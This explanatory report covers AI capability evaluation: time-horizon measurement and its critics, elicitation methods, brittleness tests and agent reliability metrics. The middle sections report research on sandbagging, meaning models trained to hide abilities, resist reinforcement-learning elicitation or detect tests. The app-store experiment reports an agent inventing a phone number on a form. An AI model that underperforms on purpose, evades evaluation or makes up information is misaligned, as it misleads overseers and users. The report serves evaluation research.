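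### Why the horizon at 99% is so hard to measure

The formula's results for q = 99% are hard to believe. GPT-5's two horizons imply a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, while those of Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, imply about 19 seconds. The comparison is rough because METR used different versions of its tasks and fitting code for the two models. But the main problem is that the curve has only two parameters, so the data on long tasks affect its predictions for very short ones.

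Failures on short tasks also affect the estimated horizon for longer ones. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only removed failures, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

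Errors in the human timings add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors probably make the 80% horizons too short, perhaps by around 20%, although METR is very unsure by how much.

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, explained in a note for METR (2026) that properly measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole current suite contains. The share of broken or unfair tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do, but this is a guess because it hasn't measured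 that range.

Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth of that rate, takes about ten million runs. They reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on inputs where failures were common. This works when failures cluster around inputs that a tester can find.

### The latest figures and the dispute over them

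In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, whereas the original paper found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, because METR considered its previous suite unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. The figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that models were weaker at work that requires judgement.

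Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the most thorough attack on the measure, argues that the human timings are too poor to support any conclusion. The original study had only about three successful timings per task, from people METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most of them would have earned more by working slowly. They also lacked context. On problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's engineers. If the contractors' times are too long, the models' measured horizons are too long as well.

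Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the answers, because about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's suite have public solutions. When METR later recalculated the 50% horizons using only its private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few public optimization tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. This suggests that leaked answers are not a large problem for most models, and that a handful of tasks can greatly change the result for the strongest ones.

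Kwa accepts much of the criticism of individual horizons. He writes that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another, and that a 50% horizon of some length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. But he defends the trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors in the timings would have to be very large, and grow with task length, to change the doubling time much.

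Witkin answers that the errors probably do grow with task length, because experts would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If the times were accurate for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the range of lengths would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 1,000. A doubling time of seven months would then become a little over nine, so growth would be slower but still exponential.

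The recent acceleration is more vulnerable to errors in task lengths because it covers a much smaller range. If the one-hour tasks do take an hour but the 27-hour ones take nine, horizons have grown ninefold since March 2025 rather than 27-fold, and the doubling time is 50% longer. Kwa reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of the longer tasks had no human timings.

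An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), mostly supports Kwa. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, which remains untested because METR hasn't published the data.

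Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, but they question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same improvement. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

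The length of the horizon on ordinary work remains uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, which imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam contrasts these with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities rather than measured by METR. The extrapolation may explain part of the gap, and impossible tasks could explain another part, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of the short tasks in a sample are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

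## How do evaluators raise a model's score, and by how much?

A 27-hour time horizon, like any score, partly reflects how hard the testers worked to get good results from the model. They can reword the prompt, write a better scaffold, let the model try many times or fine-tune it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's scores under light and strong elicitation.

### Which failures may an evaluator fix?

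Evaluators need to fix some of a model's failures, since otherwise they may be measuring bugs, but if they fix every failure they end up doing the task for the model. To balance these risks, METR (formerly ARC Evals) proposed guidelines in 2024 that sort failures by how easily someone could remove them.

A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that works for nearly every task, such as when the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Evaluators may fix such failures even in the final test, by rerunning the task, correcting the step by hand or counting the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators may try to train or engineer it away on practice tasks, but they have to leave it if it appears in the final test. The guidelines call a failure a "tradeoff" if fixing it would cause problems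 elsewhere. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry could make it fail a task that needs care. Evaluators may either patch these failures or count them as real once they have made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks.

A failure of habit is probably spurious if the model consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the error. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are may need only a sentence in the prompt. If it underestimates some tasks and overestimates others, its judgement is poor, and no single sentence will help.

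This leaves evaluators a lot of discretion, which the guidelines say they shouldn't use to lower the total score, so the result doesn't measure typical performance. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

### Prompts and reasoning

Rewording the prompt is the easiest method, and even irrelevant details in a prompt can affect the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Evaluators try to improve the answers by adding worked examples, a clear statement of the format, and facts the model may lack, such as the date or how its tools work.

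A prompt can raise a model's score by including part of the work being tested. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of software problems, provides human-written requirements and a description of the new code's interface. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the problems with these in the prompt and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. The lower score is probably unfair in part, because nobody can guess the function names that hidden tests require. But working out what a program should do is also a large part of a programmer's job, and the longer prompt leaves less of that work to the model.

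Evaluators can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Each token it writes adds another pass through the network, and the model can use its earlier intermediate results instead of producing the answer in one go. The main drawback is cost, which can differ so much between models that comparing their scores amounts to comparing how much was spent on each. Longer reasoning can also use up the tokens an agent needs to finish its task.

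### Tools and scaffolds

The best-known figures for the effect of a scaffold come from early 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. By April 2026, both figures were out of date, and *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) described the benchmark as saturated, with GPT-5 solving more than 70%.

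The best scaffolds often had built-in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. Some of the 29-point gap therefore came from engineers working out how to solve this kind of problem, and that part might not carry over to other work. The gap also depends on how many people have tried to widen it. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 the gap would be 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, probably because far less effort had gone into scaffolds for Cybench.

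In June, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of three scaffolds across five models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The baseline scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second has a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that reviews progress. The third makes the model write a plan without tools, then has the plan carried out from a fresh prompt. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones. The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs interrupted by a software fault.

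| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, the prediction held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Opus got 56% of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Perhaps scaffolds matter most on questions a model can barely answer. If so, the gap would move to harder tasks as models improve, but five models tested at about the same time can't establish a trend.

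The 28-point gap for Opus falls to 14 if the interrupted runs count as wrong, so the true figure is probably between the two. The fault mostly affected Anthropic's models when they used the two more structured scaffolds. Noise also widens every gap in the table a little, because the difference between a best and a worst score can't be negative.

The baseline, ReAct, also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the search tool in the other two scaffolds, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two structured scaffolds multiplied Opus's odds of success by 3.3 and 3.6 relative to ReAct. Most of the gap is therefore between ReAct and the other two. Because ReAct's tools differed as well as its procedure, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

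Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, because costs varied unpredictably between providers. A model that reasons at length may already do some of the planning that a scaffold imposes, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

Strong elicitation didn't always cost more. The most accurate combination, Gemini with the plan-first scaffold, was also the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 for the other scaffolds.

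### Many attempts and many models

Where a checker exists, evaluators can let the model try again. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of programming tasks in many languages, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by about 3 points in one language and about 12 in another. The samples were small, with margins of error of around 10 points on the single-attempt scores, so the gains in the two languages may not actually differ.

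Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extended this by choosing among models as well as attempts. In *The Capability Frontier*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, they ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and asked how well a user would do if they always knew which model to pick.

Taking the highest success rate observed among the models on each question and averaging over the questions would overstate this, because the highest rate is partly luck, as it is when evaluators report the best of ten setups. If all 21 models have a true success rate of 50% on a question and each tries it ten times, the highest observed rate will be 79% on average.

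To remove the luck, Fowler and colleagues calculated the inflated score for different numbers of tries per model. The score falls as the number of tries G grows, because a longer run of luck is less likely. In the simplest version, they fit the curve

score(G) = α + β × G^(−λ)

and take α, the level at which the score would settle with unlimited tries, as the corrected estimate. Their simulations showed that this curve fits well only from about 50 tries, so with ten they used a modified one. They compared its results with those of a second method, which infers how hard each question is and how good each model is at each topic. The correction turned out to be small on average, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on one programming benchmark it took the score from 53.6% to 49.1%.

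The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, so choosing the best model for each benchmark added about 6 points. Allowing ten tries from every model, with a judge that always recognizes a right answer, raised the average to 95.2%. The 82% in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is the resulting average reduction in errors, not a share of performance.

The larger gain depends on a judge that is perfect and free, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. It also takes 210 attempts per question, which raised the average cost from 17 cents to $9.34. Some of the gain may also come from guessing. With one try each, the 21 models together scored 100% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, but 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time.

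### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

Fine-tuning takes more work and access than the methods described so far. Evaluators can train the model to reproduce correct solutions, called demonstrations. If they have no demonstrations but can grade attempts, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. This works only if some of the first attempts are at least partly good.

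When any of these methods fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the method was too weak. Researchers have therefore planted known abilities in models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models. Without the password, one of these models with 7 billion weights imitated the poor programs written by a model with 1 billion.

Fine-tuning needed few demonstrations on most tasks, and it also worked on problems the demonstrations didn't cover. Examples from one recognizable group of problems unlocked the others, and sometimes even skills behind a different password. Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the skill too. However, fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions made the locked model better than the weaker one but didn't restore its full ability, no matter how many solutions the researchers used. This is a serious limit for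 abilities that no available person can match.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added a tougher lock called circuit-breaking, which reroutes the model's internal activity. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of lock on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked against circuit-breaking on programming tasks. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers passing through the network, failed even on multiple-choice questions.

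Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found out why steering fails. They looked for the direction v in which the model's internal state h differs between honest and underperforming runs. Steering pushes the state some distance along v. Le and colleagues instead set its position to the honest value t:

h → h − (h·v)v + tv

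The middle term removes the state's current position along v, and the last term adds the new one. In the most closely examined model, accuracy stayed low until the position was about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, then jumped.

On eleven password-locked models, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. But it needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which Le and colleagues got from these models by using the password. Two to five pairs of examples are enough, but an evaluator who has never seen the hidden ability may not have even that many. The method failed against circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as the most widely used approach.

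### Sandbagging, and models that recognize a test

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models for a second team to examine. Two were trained to underperform on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to find the sandbaggers without being told which they were.

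The second team classified one of the five models correctly after up to 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. The sandbaggers were convincing because they had learned to imitate a real weaker model, including its mistakes.

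Yet training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and can train every model this way and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, using demonstrations from the test itself. Training the models on other tasks, or training them not to refuse, didn't work.

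It is uncertain how far this carries over to a model that sandbags by its own strategy. Taylor and colleagues note that password locks may be easier to undo, and both of their sandbaggers came from one base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their abilities. The models succeeded by avoiding the kinds of attempts that the reinforcement learning would have strengthened. So failing to recover an ability by training is weaker evidence that a model lacks it if the model had a reason to resist.

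A model can only sandbag selectively if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found signs that Llama 3.3 70B represents this distinction internally. They had the model answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. It got 58.6% right normally and 15.6% when instructed to sandbag. Adding a line to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83% of the loss, bringing its accuracy to about 51%.

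That is a large effect for one line, but the sandbagging came from a prompt, and Taylor and colleagues found that training can make it harder to undo. Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering, which recovered at most 25%. This recovery may have had little to do with recognizing tests, because strengthening a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%.

### When people help the agent past obstacles

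In the most laborious kind of elicitation, people watch a run and step in. This suits what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long task, usually in the real world, and researchers read the record of what it did. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

In an iPhone app experiment, evaluators gave Claude Opus 4.6 the OpenClaw scaffold, a Mac, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. After two dry runs to fix faults in the setup, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

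The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had answered. Partway through, without being asked, it handed these checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold, and the researchers don't count them against the agent. The fifth time, the agent couldn't find login details it already had, asked for help, and solved the problem after someone replied. Kapoor and colleagues point out that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgement call. A user who has to restart a crashed agent may not care whether the agent or the scaffold was at fault.

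The agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. An instruction meant to bring out the agent's best performance may have made its conduct worse. The approved app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store listing had a badly formatted screenshot.

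One success shows that an agent can get an app into Apple's store at a price spammers could afford, and the researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% at the 95% confidence level. One run per model is also too few to rank two models, because two runs of the same model might differ by more than the two models do.

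### Why the best score is still a lower bound

Whatever setup an evaluator used, someone with the same access can copy it, and can then try others. If T is the set of setups that the evaluator tried and C is the set of all possible ones, then

max over T of r(c) ≤ max over C of r(c)

where r(c) is again the model's success rate under setup c. New techniques can raise the evaluator's figure without any change to the model, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

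This reasoning assumes that the score is genuine, but memorized answers, a lucky choice of setup or a scaffold fitted to the practice tasks can inflate it. The reasoning also assumes that users have the same access to the model as the evaluator. If the evaluator fine-tuned the model or had a version without safeguards, ordinary users may never reach the same score, though someone who stole the weights could.

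Nobody has a good way to calculate how far a model's true maximum is above its measured score. Starace reports that METR treated its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, after spending two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. Le and colleagues suggest that editing a model's weights or internal activity gives something closer to an upper bound, because the tester no longer relies on the model to reveal its abilities. But their own method failed against circuit-breaking, so such an estimate can also be too low.

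An agent can fail at a task without having tried obvious things. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper from much the same group as the app experiment, agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, both agents stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. A scaffold that kept them working might have helped, or might have produced more work without progress.

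Under the ARC Evals guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and a second team should then try to do so. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered it only as a conservative estimate. That result would have failed the check, because the scaffold that scored 62.2% was already on the public leaderboard.

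## How do testers find failures, and what have they found?

An evaluator who wants a high score changes the setup until the model succeeds. Testers looking for failures usually start with a task the model seems able to do and change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a question or the order of the columns in a database. If the success rate then falls, the model is brittle.

### Five ways to look for failures

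The simplest method is to run the same task several times without changing anything. This shows how often a model succeeds on that exact input, but not how it would do on a slightly different one.

Rewording requests fills some of that gap. A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and an agent should do the same thing in either case. If it doesn't, its behavior depends on how the request is worded. This test only works if both versions mean the same thing, since a paraphrase that drops one of the customer's conditions is a different task.

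Testers can also change the names or numbers in a problem, or add an irrelevant fact. This helps them tell whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it, since a model that has memorized an answer may repeat it after the numbers change. But new numbers can also make a problem harder, as the awkward multiplications did for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The best tests include control questions that use the same numbers in an easier problem.

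Testers can sabotage the tools an agent uses. They make a website time out or a database return garbled text, and see whether the agent tries again, finds another way or gives up. This shows how the agent copes with faults the tester thought of, which may not be the ones it will meet.

Users find failures that no tester would have imagined, and their reports prove that these failures happen in real use, but not how often. If a model answers a billion questions and gets one in a million wrong, it makes a thousand mistakes, and people will post the silliest ones online. The reports are still a good source of ideas for tests.

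Unlike the testers who use these methods, deliberate attackers act as opponents and search for the input that makes a system perform as badly as they can manage. Researchers have used this approach to beat Go programs that play better than any human.

### Two early tests with altered maths problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school maths problems from a popular benchmark into templates. The researchers filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They tested mostly small open models, but also OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

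Scores varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone could explain a gap that large, even if the model weren't brittle. If a model had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores over 50 tests of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart.

Adding an irrelevant fact to the problems had a stronger effect, lowering scores by up to about 65 points. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Even o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers and lost the least, fell from about 95% to 77%.

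Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a single puzzle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

Testers wrote four versions of a problem that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and ran each version 60 times on GPT-4. The model was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The pattern held whether the prompt asked the model to think carefully or allowed it to give only the final number.

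The controls make this experiment better than most of its kind. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same opening and similar numbers, but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle. The models solved all of these without large swings in accuracy. They could evidently read the problem, do the addition and count Alice as a girl, so the researchers concluded that the models were failing to recognize the same structure in all four versions.

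Reasoning models did better on average, but the scores of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 still varied widely between versions. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results can't show whether the best models of late 2026 have the same weakness. A perfect score today would also be hard to interpret, because the Alice puzzle and the GSM-Symbolic problems have been public since 2024 and models may have trained on them. Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Alice problems, and its success rate rose from zero to high across the versions. They also found signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had benefited from older versions leaking into its training data.

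### How Humanity's First Exam works

Google's Humanity's First Exam avoids this difficulty by using newly written questions and keeping 432 of its 544 prompts private. After collecting users' complaints, Kelly and colleagues tried 500 prompts and found that questions in broad categories such as "visual perception" often tested several skills at once. They divided the categories into 23 narrow skills and wrote new seed questions that each tested only one.

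At least one of five models current in May and June 2026 had to get a seed question wrong. Two of the models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have tilted the questions slightly towards the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it with common sense, and that a leading model would look absurd if it failed. The researchers call this last requirement "shock value", and it favours embarrassing mistakes over those with serious consequences.

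321 seeds met these conditions. The final exam covers 20 skills and has 136 families, each with a seed and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Models answered every prompt six times and could not search the web or run code.

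The exam applies pass@k and pass^k to whole families:

- Family pass^4 gives credit only if the model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers.
- Family pass@4 is far more lenient, and gives credit if the model solves the family at least once.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. A model can lose credit on family pass^4 by occasionally failing a prompt it usually gets right, or by always failing one of the four variations.

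This measure is severe, because a single mistake in a family's 24 answers cuts its score from 1 to one third by the standard estimate. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to a prompt, and if one answer is wrong, just five of those choices contain only correct answers.

### How the 18 models did

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, but all five scored 100% on family pass@4. Even the weakest of the 18 models came close to 100% on family pass@4, so almost every model could solve almost every family sometimes. The gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

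OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the family measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%. Astra and Fable are the top two models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but their family scores differ by almost 19 points. With only 136 families, the margin of error on Astra's score is roughly four or five points either way, so the difference is much too large to be noise.

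The two Astra figures also show that its mistakes are concentrated in a small number of families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time, but its actual score is 92.4%. Most users with simple questions would therefore find Astra almost perfectly dependable, while a few would repeatedly run into the same problem.

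Astra answers correctly 16 times in a row for more than nine in ten question families, though no model did so across the whole exam. Some of the press coverage gives a bleaker picture. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news item, repeats a report that even Astra can't answer correctly 16 times in a row.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Four raters tried each seed, and the exam kept only seeds that at least three of them got right. According to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, several points below the best models. The comparison is rough because the models' scores also cover the variations, and it doesn't show who is more consistent because the human figure comes from single attempts. But it suggests that some questions are trickier than the exam's name implies, and that a person working through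 all 544 prompts would make mistakes too.

### Why so many of the mistakes involve pictures

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths, and 23% from miscounting objects.

Image prompts accounted for 73% of the mistakes, partly because they make up 58% of the exam (316 of 544 prompts). If images and text were equally hard, image prompts would account for about 58% of the mistakes. Models were wrong roughly twice as often on an image prompt as on a text prompt, a smaller difference than "73% of errors" might suggest.

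Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts, because a model that has misread the colour of a letter will still be working from the wrong colour however long it reasons. In a word problem, everything the model needs is in the text, so it can go back and check. The early tests with kiwis and Alice's brother used only text, so longer reasoning may have fixed much of the weakness they found, but we can't tell from the exam because it doesn't include those problems.

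The exam leaves out tools so that the results reflect the model and not its scaffold. An agent that could zoom in on the neon sign might do better. Each prompt is also a single question with a single answer, so the exam doesn't measure what happens when small mistakes accumulate over a long task.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues studied agents that use tools over many steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 questions from GAIA and on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

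The agents did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, written by GPT-4o, and with changes to the tools, such as renamed fields or a different date format. In another round, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence, and a language model checked the records for broken rules.

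From these runs they calculated twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts end the same way, is a good one to work through by hand. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

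1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 on it. One that succeeds four times in five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The tester averages these scores over all the tasks. If two agents are both 90% accurate, one that always fails the same tasks and always passes the rest scores 1, while one that fails every task one time in ten scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

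Rabanser and colleagues report low consistency, but the true figure is, if anything, slightly lower, because they estimated it from only five runs. Five tosses of a fair coin will sometimes all land the same way, so an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The other three consistency metrics compare which actions the agent took, in what order, and how much time and money it used. The robustness metrics divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when tools fail gets 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

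Three metrics assess predictability using the agent's stated confidence. Calibration measures whether that confidence matches the agent's success rate, for example whether it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which results to check. The third metric, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

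The safety metrics measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that does the worst possible thing in one task in a hundred, and otherwise behaves perfectly, still scores 0.99 for safety.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Results |
|---|---|---|
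| Consistency | Outcomes, actions, order of actions and costs across identical runs | Low outcome consistency in all models. Agents chose similar actions each time but in varying order, and costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and changed formats. Sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models. |
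| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success | Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA. |
| Safety | Frequency and severity of broken rules | Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA over 24 months of model releases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier.

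They find it counterintuitive that agents recovered from broken tools but had trouble with paraphrased instructions. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, so the agent knows something has gone wrong, while nothing alerts it to a misread instruction. Some of GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have changed the task slightly, which would make the agents look more brittle than they are.

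The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and with only 26 tasks, a single one can move an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. They tested only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have given a different profile. They also set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, so the scores may overstate how consistent those models would be at a higher temperature that maximized their accuracy.

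### Are these measures just accuracy under another name?

Critics can object that a capable enough agent would automatically be reliable, which would make separate reliability metrics redundant. They can also object that some of the variation that lowers an agent's score is harmless. For example, if an agent always books the right flight, few customers care whether it checked the price or the date first.

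Rabanser and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that the dimensions are independent of raw capability, since a strong system can be erratic and a weak one can be dependable within its limits. Their results give this some support, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and reasoning models improved less in reliability than in accuracy.

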